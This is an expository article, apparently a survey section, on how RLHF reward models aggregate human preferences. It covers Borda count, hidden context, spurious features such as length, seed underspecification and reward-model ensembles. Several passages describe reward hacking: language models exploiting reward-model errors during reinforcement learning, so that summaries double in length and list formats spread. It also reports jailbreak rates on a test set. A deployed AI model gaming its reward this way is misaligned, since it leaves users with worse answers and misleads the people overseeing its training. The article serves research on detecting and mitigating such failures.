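Nobody ranks C first, but C's share of the pool determines whether A or B gets the higher score. Without C, the data consist of a single 60–40 vote for A over B, and A scores 0.41 higher. If the pool has equal amounts of A and B, A ranks first when C makes up less than 20% of the pool and B ranks first when C makes up more, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases.

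The tipping point can be much lower. In an example from Shirali and colleagues with two equally large groups and three responses, raising the third response's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. This small change is enough because people split 50.2% to 49.8% between those two.

The same team applied the calculation to a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers estimated a reward for each answer, from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely), among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. D had the highest average reward, but C ranked first by Borda count, even though it was only the second or third choice of each group. C lost first place when the researchers shifted a fifth of the sampling weight between answers. The respondents never compared the answers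 in pairs, so these rewards depend on an assumed model of choice.

Language models usually write the pool of responses in a preference dataset, and they often give the same answer in several wordings. If the pool contains three paraphrases of A, three of B and one copy of C, C makes up a seventh of it, and A ranks above B. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so that paraphrases share their influence. The weights depend on how developers choose to measure distance between texts.

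The theorem also requires the two responses in each pair to be drawn independently from the pool. Filters that discard close pairs, like those used for Llama 3 and HelpSteer2, break this condition. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note that Borda count is undefined when developers sample pairs in a correlated way, and they see no obvious way to extend the theorem. The choice of pairs still affects the ranking. If nobody compares A with B in the example, A's score settles 0.41 above C's, while B's rises without limit because B always beats C. The reward model then scores B far above A, although 60% of people prefer A.

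Taking a majority vote on each pair before training changes the ranking rule again. With enough voters, it becomes the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A comes first because it beats both others. With only three random voters per pair, B still leads, winning 68% of its majority votes on average to A's 65%. With five voters, A leads by 68% to 66%. The number of annotators per pair can therefore affect which response the reward model ranks first.

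### Helpful and harmless labels in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested these ideas on data that mixed two objectives instead of different people's preferences. Anthropic had asked people to choose the more helpful and honest reply in some comparisons and the more harmless reply in others. When developers combine the two sets, the reward model doesn't receive the criterion used in each comparison.

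At first, the reward models could infer from the prompt which objective the annotator had used, because most harmlessness prompts tried to provoke bad behaviour. The team therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the original annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time, so the new labels are far from exact.

The researchers fine-tuned reward models from Llama-2-7B and tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained a safe reply and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful reply scored higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often a model's scores matched people's choices on held-out helpfulness comparisons.

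They also trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each reply, either as a mean and a spread or as probabilities for ten reward levels. The "cautious" rows give the results of ranking replies by the 1st percentile of this distribution instead of its average.

| Labels used in training | Type of reward model | Helpfulness accuracy | Jailbreak rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| helpfulness only | one score | 72.6% | 52.4% |
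| harmlessness only | one score | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| both | one score | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| both | mean and spread | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| both | mean and spread, cautious | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| both | ten levels | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| both | ten levels, cautious | 66.2% | 13.4% |

When trained on both sets, the standard model, which gives each reply one score, scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of the pairs. The model trained only on harmlessness did so in 3.7%. The researchers say this is because harmful replies often look more helpful than refusals, which raises their Borda count. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but many other ways of averaging two objectives would also give an intermediate rate.

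A smaller synthetic experiment tests the theorem more directly. Each option is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility is $a$. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden variable sets its utility to $2a$ or zero with equal probability. The average utility is $a$ in both ranges, so the option at 1 is best on average. But its Borda count is 55%, compared with 89% for the option at 0.79. The learned scores closely followed the Borda counts, not the average utilities.

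To detect hidden context, the team measured how much of the variation in predicted rewards comes from differences between replies:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]+\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and spread predicted for each reply. A low $r^2$ suggests that something missing from the text affected the judgments. For the mean-and-spread model, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the two combined. For the ten-level model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since one model scored 0.53 on the combined labels and the other scored 0.53 on harmlessness alone, developers need a comparable unmixed dataset to interpret the value.

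The spread can also flag individual replies. One jailbreak asked for an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-spread model gave the harmful article a higher average score than the refusal, but also a wider spread, so the refusal ranked higher at the low end of the score range. The cautious ten-level model ranked the harmful reply higher in about 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. Disagreement between individual people was harder to detect in the later tests on MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

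### The case for and against Borda count

B is a defensible winner in the example because everyone ranks it first or second, whereas 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over ones that a narrow majority supports and others strongly oppose. If everyone prefers one response to another, Borda count also ranks the preferred response higher.

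Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, defends even the influence of C. The economist Kenneth Arrow required a group's ranking of A and B to depend only on how people rank those two. Maskin considers this too strict because it rules out considering how strongly people feel. In the example, the majority places A directly above B, but the minority places C between B and A, which suggests that its preference for B is stronger. Borda count is the only rule that satisfies a relaxed version of Arrow's condition and several common requirements. Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extended this result from a continuum of voters to finite groups in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*.

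That argument is weaker for preference data than for an election. Voters rank a known list of candidates, whereas C's influence here depends on how often a language model happened to write it. Comparisons are also poor evidence of how strongly people feel. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest. In another, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest. Both populations split evenly between A and B, but B is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this case to prove that no method can always recover average utility from pooled comparisons. They also show that Borda count gives the same order as average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option.

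Developers adopted the Bradley-Terry loss as a statistical model of noisy choices. Borda count came with it, and they did not choose that voting rule for its merits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every preference-learning objective implicitly defines a collective decision rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) offers losses that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose a rule deliberately.

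A reward model used in practice may also lack Borda count's strengths. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies models that compute scores as a weighted sum of fixed text features. Even when everyone prefers one response to another, such a model can rank them the other way round, because the same weights must also fit all the other comparisons. A model that can give each response any score may still favor a mediocre compromise. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly wants short summaries, another strongly wants long ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Borda count ranks medium summaries first, although their average reward is the lowest.

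Gölz and colleagues calculate how much average utility the pooled score can lose in the worst case. Suppose that 99% of the time, people choose the best possible option over the worst. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more than the best achievable average divided by about 2.3. Nash learning, which looks for a language model whose replies people prefer at least half the time over those of any other model, reaches that limit. For Borda count, the worst-case factor is between 2.3 and 5.5. With correlated pairs, the loss from standard RLHF has no upper limit. The researchers constructed these worst cases, so they don't show how much utility actual chatbots lose.

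Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If just over a third of the majority group in the example falsely chose C over B, B's average win rate would fall below 60% and A would rank first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines random dictatorship, a rule that removes this incentive by letting one randomly chosen person's preferences decide the outcome.

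### Rewards for individual users

Another approach is to stop asking one score to serve everyone. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) propose variational preference learning in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. An encoder network reads several comparisons by one annotator and produces a probability distribution $q$ over a vector $z$, which summarises that person's preferences. The reward then depends on $z$ as well as on the prompt and response. For a given comparison, the training loss is

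$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for that person. The second keeps $q$ close to a fixed distribution $p$, which limits how much the model can infer from a few answers.

The method needs several comparisons from each annotator and a record of which answers came from the same person, but no demographic information. The comparisons must also help distinguish the groups. In the example, a single choice between A and B, or between A and C, is enough to identify someone's group, but a choice between B and C doesn't help because everyone prefers B.

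Poddar and colleagues report improvements of 10% to 25% over earlier methods, including distributional preference learning, on language datasets with conflicting preferences. A distributional model can show that people differ about a reply, but it cannot predict which of them will like it. Halpern and colleagues review results showing that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to work out the mix of groups in a population under certain assumptions, but one is not. They also warn that tailoring replies to each user may reinforce that user's existing views.

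New users have to make a few comparisons before the model can adapt to them. Until then, developers need a default reply, which requires a rule for weighing the groups against each other. Separate reward models don't provide that rule, because pairwise choices leave the scale of each person's rewards uncertain.

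## When each response is compared only once

Scores follow average win rates when people compare every pair of responses many times. But in many preference datasets, each response appears in only one comparison.

### 130 chatbots and 80,000 replies

Sun and colleagues contrast this with Chatbot Arena, which uses the Bradley-Terry model much as statisticians first did, to rank competitors. Visitors had made more than 1.7 million comparisons between 130 language models, so each model had taken part in over 26,000 on average. Arena needed only 130 scores and didn't have to predict how a new model would do. A reward-model dataset often has only $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, and the reward model also has to score new responses.

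Estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, partly because chains of comparisons must link all the items before they can share one scale. It takes about $\tfrac12 N\ln N$ random comparisons just to include every item at least once. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) notes that the comparison graph can be disconnected below that rate.

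| | Chatbot Arena | Dataset of 40,000 separate pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items to score | 130 | 80,000 |
| Comparisons per item | 26,000 | 1 |
| Random comparisons needed to link all items | about 320 | about 450,000 |

Sun and colleagues cite a method that needs on the order of $N\log^3 N$ comparisons. Later work reduced this to $N\log N$ for uniformly random pairs, according to Han, Luo and Xu (2026) in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. They extend the theory to uneven designs, in which some pairs are much more likely to be compared than others, with one extra logarithmic factor.

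Their error bound treats each comparison as an electrical wire. The error in the estimated difference between two items depends partly on the resistance of the whole network between them, so many short chains of comparisons give a better estimate than one long chain. The rest of the bound depends on how well connected the network is overall. In a dataset of separate pairs, no comparisons link one pair to another. Within each pair, the winner never loses, so the best-fitting difference is infinite. Fitting a separate score to each of these 80,000 responses would therefore give 40,000 infinite differences and no way to rank responses from different pairs.

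### Why training works anyway

Training works because a reward model scores features that many responses share, much as a sports analyst might rate a new team from its players and budget before its first match. Statisticians added features to the Bradley-Terry model as early as 1973. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of features, $r=w\cdot\phi$, and the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is

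$$P(1\succ 2)=\sigma\big(w\cdot(\phi_1-\phi_2)\big).$$

This is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. It has one unknown weight per feature, however many responses there are. With 100 features and 40,000 comparisons, there are 400 comparisons for each weight.

Neural reward models extend the same idea. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the language model Gemma 2B turned each prompt and response into an embedding, a fixed list of numbers, and a small three-layer network turned the embedding into a score. In most reward models, training also adjusts the language model's weights. Either way, if people prefer a reply that cites its sources, training also raises the scores of other replies that cite theirs.

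*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which such judgments carry over to new responses. The features must include everything about the text that affects people's choices. Nothing about the annotators must influence both the pairs they see and the responses they choose, as happens when medical experts write technical questions and also like technical answers. Finally, every combination of features must have some chance of appearing in the data, because comparisons cannot separate the effects of two features that always occur together. This condition is hard to meet because some features nearly always do. Complete answers, for example, are rarely short.

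### Length and accuracy

Suppose a reward model uses two features of an answer, its length $\ell$ and its accuracy $a$, and computes $r=w_\ell\,\ell+w_a\,a$. In every judged pair, the winner is one unit longer and one unit more accurate. The loss on each pair is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(w_\ell+w_a).$$

Only the sum of the weights matters, so weights of 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 0 and 4 fit the data equally well. In an unjudged pair where one answer is a unit longer and the other is a unit more accurate, the longer answer leads by $w_\ell-w_a$, which is 4, 0 or −4 for these three sets of weights.

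Gradient descent arrives at one set of weights. The slope of the loss is the same for both weights, so if they start at zero, they stay equal as they grow, and the two responses get the same score.

Suppose the developers record length in units half the size, which doubles every length figure. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(2w_\ell+w_a)$, and its slope is twice as steep for $w_\ell$ as for $w_a$. The weight on length therefore grows twice as fast, and it also multiplies numbers twice as large, so length counts four times as much as accuracy. Doubling the accuracy figures instead makes accuracy count four times as much as length. The table shows the weights when training stops with the judged winners ahead by 4.

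| Change to the features | $w_\ell$ | $w_a$ | Lead of the judged winner | Lead of the longer answer in the unjudged pair | Predicted chance that people prefer the longer answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| length doubled | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 | 92% |
| accuracy doubled | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4 | −2.4 | 8% |

All three rows use the same judgments and have the same loss, 0.018. Increasing the length figures by 10% would raise the predicted chance from 50% to 59%. Longer training makes the predictions more extreme. In the second row, by the time the judged winners lead by 10 points, the longer answer leads by 6, which gives it a 99.8% predicted chance of being preferred.

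Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove a general version of this result. When a weighted sum of features can predict every label correctly, gradient descent without a penalty gradually approaches the maximum-margin direction. This is the direction of the weights with the smallest sum of squares that still give every judged winner at least a certain lead. A feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to produce the same lead, so gradient descent favours it. A penalty on squared weights has the same effect. This tendency to choose one of many functions that fit the data is called an inductive bias.

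Even with noisier judgments, the model's prediction for the unjudged pair would depend on how length is scaled. If only 80% of people chose the longer and more accurate answer, the judged winner's lead would stop growing at 1.39, but doubling the length figures would still make the model predict that 70% of people prefer the longer answer in the unjudged pair.

A judgment that separates length from accuracy would help. If someone compared the longer answer with the more accurate one and chose the more accurate one, the maximum-margin weights would put no weight on length. But Soudry and colleagues show that gradient descent approaches those weights very slowly, and InstructGPT's developers trained the reward model for only one pass over the data, so one such judgment among thousands could have little effect.

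### Swapping the colours

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, ran a similar test with simulated robot arms. Each scene had a large cube and a small one, and the preferred clip was always the one in which the arm handled the large cube. During training, the large cube had a fixed colour for each task, such as red for picking and blue for pushing. The researchers trained separate Bradley-Terry reward models on numerical descriptions of the scenes and on images, then swapped the colours for the test.

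| Task | Numerical input, original colours | Numerical input, swapped | Images, original colours | Images, swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

In the pulling task, both reward models predicted every preference correctly while the colours stayed the same. After the colours were swapped, the model trained on numerical input was still right 86.7% of the time, while the one trained on images nearly always preferred the smaller cube. The rule for choosing the winner was the same for both models, but the features each network could most easily use differed. The networks also had different architectures, which may explain part of the gap.

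Hwang and colleagues increased the number of comparisons of the same kind from 200 to 2,000 per task, but this only marginally improved a Bradley-Terry model trained on two tasks together. Giving a reason with each preference ("the cube is larger") worked better. Their method splits the representation of a clip into a part aligned with the stated reason and a remainder, then trains the model to account for the preference with the aligned part. With images and four training tasks, this raised accuracy on the swapped picking task from 53.3% to 96.0%.

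### Lists, jargon and length in chatbot data

Features that are only partly correlated can also cause problems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then built training sets with different correlations between the two ratings. They tested the reward models on new pairs like the training data and on pairs in which the correlation was negative.

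| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy when the correlation is negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

An ordinary test on held-out pairs would show almost none of this decline. In the full UltraFeedback dataset, the correlation is 0.63.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for the source of such errors in the training data of four public reward models. All four were trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets. The researchers examined 2,500 of its pairs for five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. When only one response in a pair had a list-like structure, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

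The team then used a language model to write pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, and asked three people to judge each pair. On the jargon pairs, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges more than half the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

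But an imbalance in the training data doesn't always produce an error. Structure had a larger imbalance than jargon, yet the reward models disagreed with people least about structure, because people also preferred the structured versions.

The strongest evidence that training pairs matter comes from changing them. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite rejected responses to add jargon, padding or another feature, then trained the reward models further on pairs that ranked the rewritten response below the chosen one. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, which the models had already favoured less than people did. No person judged the new pairs. The researchers assumed that a rejected response was still worse than the chosen one after the feature was added.

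Length is a harder case because people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), the chosen responses in preference datasets tend to be longer, so reward models can use length as a stand-in for quality. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that thorough explanations tend to be longer and that some users ask for detail. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that spurious correlation alone does not explain length bias, and notes that attempts to remove the bias often overcorrect. In one case that *Reward Bias Substitution* cites, balancing lengths in the training data lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

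### What the convergence theorem covers

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural Bradley-Terry reward model can learn people's true preference probabilities even when each response appears only once. As the number of comparisons grows, the average error in the predicted probabilities shrinks to zero. They measure the error with a version of the KL divergence that limits how much one extreme prediction can add. The theorem has several assumptions:

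- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with one true reward for each response.
- The true reward is a smooth function of a known, fixed embedding, so similar embeddings have similar rewards.
- Few pairs have a preference probability close to 0 or 1.
- The network grows with the dataset in a prescribed way, with limits on the size and number of its weights, and training gets close to the lowest possible loss.

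The average error is calculated over pairs drawn the same way as the training pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that the estimated reward converges to the real one up to an additive constant, but whether it does depends on which pairs people judge. When 80% of people choose the winner in the length and accuracy example, any weights that produce a lead of 1.39 predict the judged pairs perfectly. Their average error is therefore zero, even though different weights give different predictions for the unjudged pair.

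This limit matters in reinforcement learning, where the language model drifts away from the kinds of responses people judged. It also matters in best-of-n selection, because a reward model with a small average error across 500 candidates can still be badly wrong about the few it ranks highest.

The speed of convergence depends heavily on the number of features. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error bound shrinks in proportion to

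$$n^{-s/(s+d)},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of features in the embedding, and $s$ is larger for smoother rewards. With $s=4$ and $d=4$, a hundred times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of ten. With $d=1{,}000$, it cuts the bound by only 1.8%. Because this is an upper limit on the error, a real reward model may learn much faster, especially if the quality of a response depends on only a few directions in the embedding. But the theorem alone doesn't explain why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough.

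The proof also gives a reason to compare responses with similar rewards. A small error in the predicted probability becomes an error in the score difference that is about four times as large near a 50% preference and about 100 times as large near 99%. Filters that keep only strong preferences, like Llama 3's, remove the pairs that best determine the size of a score difference.

### When only the order matters

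The same researchers turn their point about best-of-n selection, that only the order of the scores matters, into a formal requirement. Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one. For any two responses with different true rewards, they require only that

$$\big(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2)\big)\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big)>0.$$

Order consistency means that the learned scores put the responses in the right order. It allows simpler training methods than Bradley-Terry. One tested alternative labels every winner 1 and every loser 0, trains an ordinary classifier on the individual responses, and uses the classifier's log-odds of winning as the reward. Since the classifier estimates how often a response wins against the opponents it meets, its ideal scores rank responses by average win rate.

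Sun and colleagues also prove that a reward model that matches annotators' choices tends to match the true order, but the guarantee requires very accurate annotators. For example, suppose a reward model matches 99.75% of annotations, and annotators choose the truly better response at least 97.3% of the time on every pair. The theorem then guarantees the right order on 75% of pairs. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so the guarantee is of little use for data like theirs.

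Reinforcement learning depends on how widely the scores are spread as well as on their order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if the rewards for the starting language model's responses have little variance, the true reward improves slowly, even if the reward model ranks the responses accurately. A more accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training if its scores vary less. Dividing every score by 100 leaves the order unchanged but reduces the variance by a factor of 10,000.

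### Comparing answers to different questions

To see which kinds of annotation work best, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Six language models wrote the responses, and existing reward models labeled them in place of human annotators. These simulated annotators chose the better response with probability $\sigma(k\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the score difference and $k$ is the annotator's skill. The researchers varied $k$ so that between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong, and used between 5,000 and 40,000 annotations. They judged each trained reward model by the quality of the response it picked from 500 candidates.

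The classifiers generally picked better responses than the Bradley-Terry models and lost less quality as annotators made more mistakes. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The team also tested cross-prompt comparisons, in which annotators compare responses to different prompts. These responses usually differ more in quality than responses to the same prompt, and annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. If the rewards of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the share of correct labels depends only on $k\tau$, where $k$ measures the annotators' skill. Doubling the spread of quality therefore helps as much as doubling their skill. The share is 67.5% when $k\tau=1$ and 77.8% when $k\tau=2$. The researchers prove that, under fairly general assumptions, cross-prompt comparisons never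 lower the expected share of correct labels.

In the experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses than those trained on comparisons within prompts. To find out where the gain came from, the researchers chose pairs from ten responses to each prompt. When they used the two middle-ranked responses, comparisons within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. When they used the best and worst responses, the kind of comparison made little difference. Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt differed in score about as little as the middle-ranked ones, which suggests that ordinary preference datasets contain many pairs that are hard to judge.

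These results depend on annotators who can always compare answers to different prompts. A reward model can do this because it gives every answer a number, but a person may not be able to say whether a good exercise plan is better than a good explanation of a tax rule. The simulated annotators' rankings across prompts also may not reflect human judgments, because they may have learned only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, which don't directly determine how answers to different prompts should rank.

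## Twenty-five reward models trained on the same comparisons

If human comparisons leave part of a ranking open, training several reward models on the same comparisons should produce different rankings. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by keeping the judgments and training method the same and changing only the random seeds, which control the random choices made during training.

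The Google researchers pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed determined a model's starting weights and the sample of web text it was trained on. They then finetuned each model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Two tasks used human comparisons, one of summaries of Reddit posts and the other of replies in Anthropic's helpfulness data. A third used labels on single items.

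### Equal accuracy, different choices

On held-out comparisons, the 25 largest reward models matched people's choices on 71.4% of summary pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. On helpfulness pairs they averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The smaller models were slightly less accurate, and their accuracy varied just as little. A developer would have little reason to choose one of the 25 over another based on an ordinary accuracy test.

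The researchers then had a language model write new responses, and each reward model scored them. The table shows how often two of the largest reward models gave the highest score to the same response.

| Responses to choose from | Chance | Summaries, different pretraining seeds | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Helpfulness, different pretraining seeds | Helpfulness, same pretraining seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
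| 2 | 50% | 78% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
| 4 | 25% | 62% | 74% | 67% | 75% |
| 16 | 6% | 40% | 57% | 44% | 55% |
| 32 | 3% | 32% | 50% | 35% | 47% |

The first row covers pairs of new responses that nobody had judged. Changing the pretraining seed reversed the order of about one pair in five, and changing only the finetuning seed reversed about one in seven. So the human comparisons and everything else the models shared determined the order of most of these pairs, but far from all. When picking the best of 16 responses, reward models with different pretraining seeds made different choices more than half the time at every model size.

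A different pick can still be a good one, since several of the 16 responses may have nearly equal scores. Eisenstein and colleagues checked this by scoring each pick with the other reward models. For the largest summary models, picking from 16 responses instead of taking one at random raised the score by 1.78 points on the reward model used to pick. The gain was 1.58 points on reward models with the same pretraining seed and 1.35 points, about three quarters of 1.78, on those with different pretraining seeds.

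This is a case of underspecification, meaning that training doesn't determine which of several differently behaving models results. Accuracy can't reveal it, because it measures how many mistakes a model makes but not which pairs they occur on. Two reward models that each match 71% of human choices might agree with each other on every pair, or on as few as 42% if they never err on the same pair. Held-out comparisons also come from the same source as the training data, while the language model's new responses do not.

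### Why the pretraining seed matters more

All reward models built from one pretrained model start with the same features. The finetuning seed usually changes only the starting weights of the new final layer and the order of the training examples.

The earlier example with length and accuracy shows why this difference matters. When the two features are on the same scale, training changes both weights equally, so any gap between their starting values persists. If the weight on length starts 0.5 higher, the longer answer in the unjudged pair leads by 0.5 throughout training, so the model predicts that 62% of people will prefer it. A different pretrained model may represent length more strongly. The longer answer's lead then grows with training, as it did when the length figures were doubled, while the effect of the starting weights stays the same. In a real reward model, finetuning also changes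 the features, so the contrast is less sharp.

The result matters for checking one reward model with another. Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of Anthropic's comparisons, then used one to train the assistant and the other to measure its progress. Eisenstein and colleagues think this check may have understated how far the assistant was exploiting errors in its reward model, because both reward models came from models pretrained on the same data.

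The reward models also disagreed more when a language model was trained against one of them. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries per prompt and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings became less alike as reinforcement learning continued and moved the summaries away from the kind people had judged, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models with different pretraining seeds agreed least.

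### Combining five scores

One remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores developers combine into one. The way they combine the scores can determine which reply ranks higher in a pair that people never judged. Suppose four reward models give reply A a score of 3 and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give reply B a score of 1.5.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Higher reply |
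| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| Median | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0 | 1.5 | B |
| Lowest score | −2 | 1.5 | B |

The last two rules are conservative because a single low score can lower a reply's ranking. The median and the lowest score require the models to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair to keep the scores centred near zero.

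They tested ensembles of five reward models, using a larger reward model as the judge. At the largest size tested, the summary that a single reward model picked from 64 beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models with different finetuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. On helpfulness, with 32 replies to choose from, the corresponding figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. The rule for combining the five scores made little difference overall, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

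Ensembles helped more in reinforcement learning with small reward models. The next table shows the average score the larger model gave to helpfulness replies from policies trained against the 220-million-parameter reward models. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores as the reward.

| KL penalty $\beta$ | Single reward model | Five finetuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
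| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With a strong penalty, the three methods did about equally well. With a weak one, the language model trained against a single reward model got much worse, and the pretraining ensemble prevented most of the damage. The judge was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. A second judge, Google's PaLM 2, had not been trained on those comparisons. It also favoured ensembles over single reward models, but it found more cases in which further training made the replies worse.

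In an earlier study, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles whose members differed only in their finetuning seeds. They found that cautious rules for combining the members' scores practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n selection. In reinforcement learning, the same rules also needed a small KL penalty. But the study used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, both to label the training pairs and to grade the results. Ensembles did less well in the Google experiments, which used human comparisons.

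### When all five models are wrong

Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that even the pretraining ensembles did not prevent. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies used a particular list format, so the comparisons provided little evidence that people favoured it. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the replies used that format. Summaries became about twice as long, although the summaries people had preferred were only slightly longer than those they had rejected. The share of text copied from the post also grew.

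All five reward models scored these changes as improvements, so no averaging rule could remove the error. The researchers cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning moves the language model far from that data, where the reward models can all overextend the same pattern.

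Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot expose a shared error. Leaving aside differences in scale and offset, write the score that reward model $j$ gives a response as its true quality $q$ plus an error $e_j$. For any number $h$,

$$r_j=q+e_j=(q+h)+(e_j-h).$$

If five reward models all score a response 2, its quality may be 2 and their errors zero. Its quality could just as well be −1, with every model overrating it by 3. Telling these cases apart requires outside information, such as a human judgment. Agreement among reward models is therefore evidence that people would make the same choice only if there is a separate reason to think the models' errors are independent.

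Adding more models doesn't solve this. If each model's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between errors is $\rho$, the error of the mean of $J$ models has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to 60% of a single model's. Twenty-five models reduce it only to 52%, and no number of models can take it below 50%.

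### Ten scores from one frozen model

Reward models can also disagree when they share every feature. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained a reward model from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google language model, on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze everything except the final layer, added nine more final layers beside it, and continued training all ten. Each of these final layers, called reward heads, had only 2,048 weights and computed its own score from the same features.

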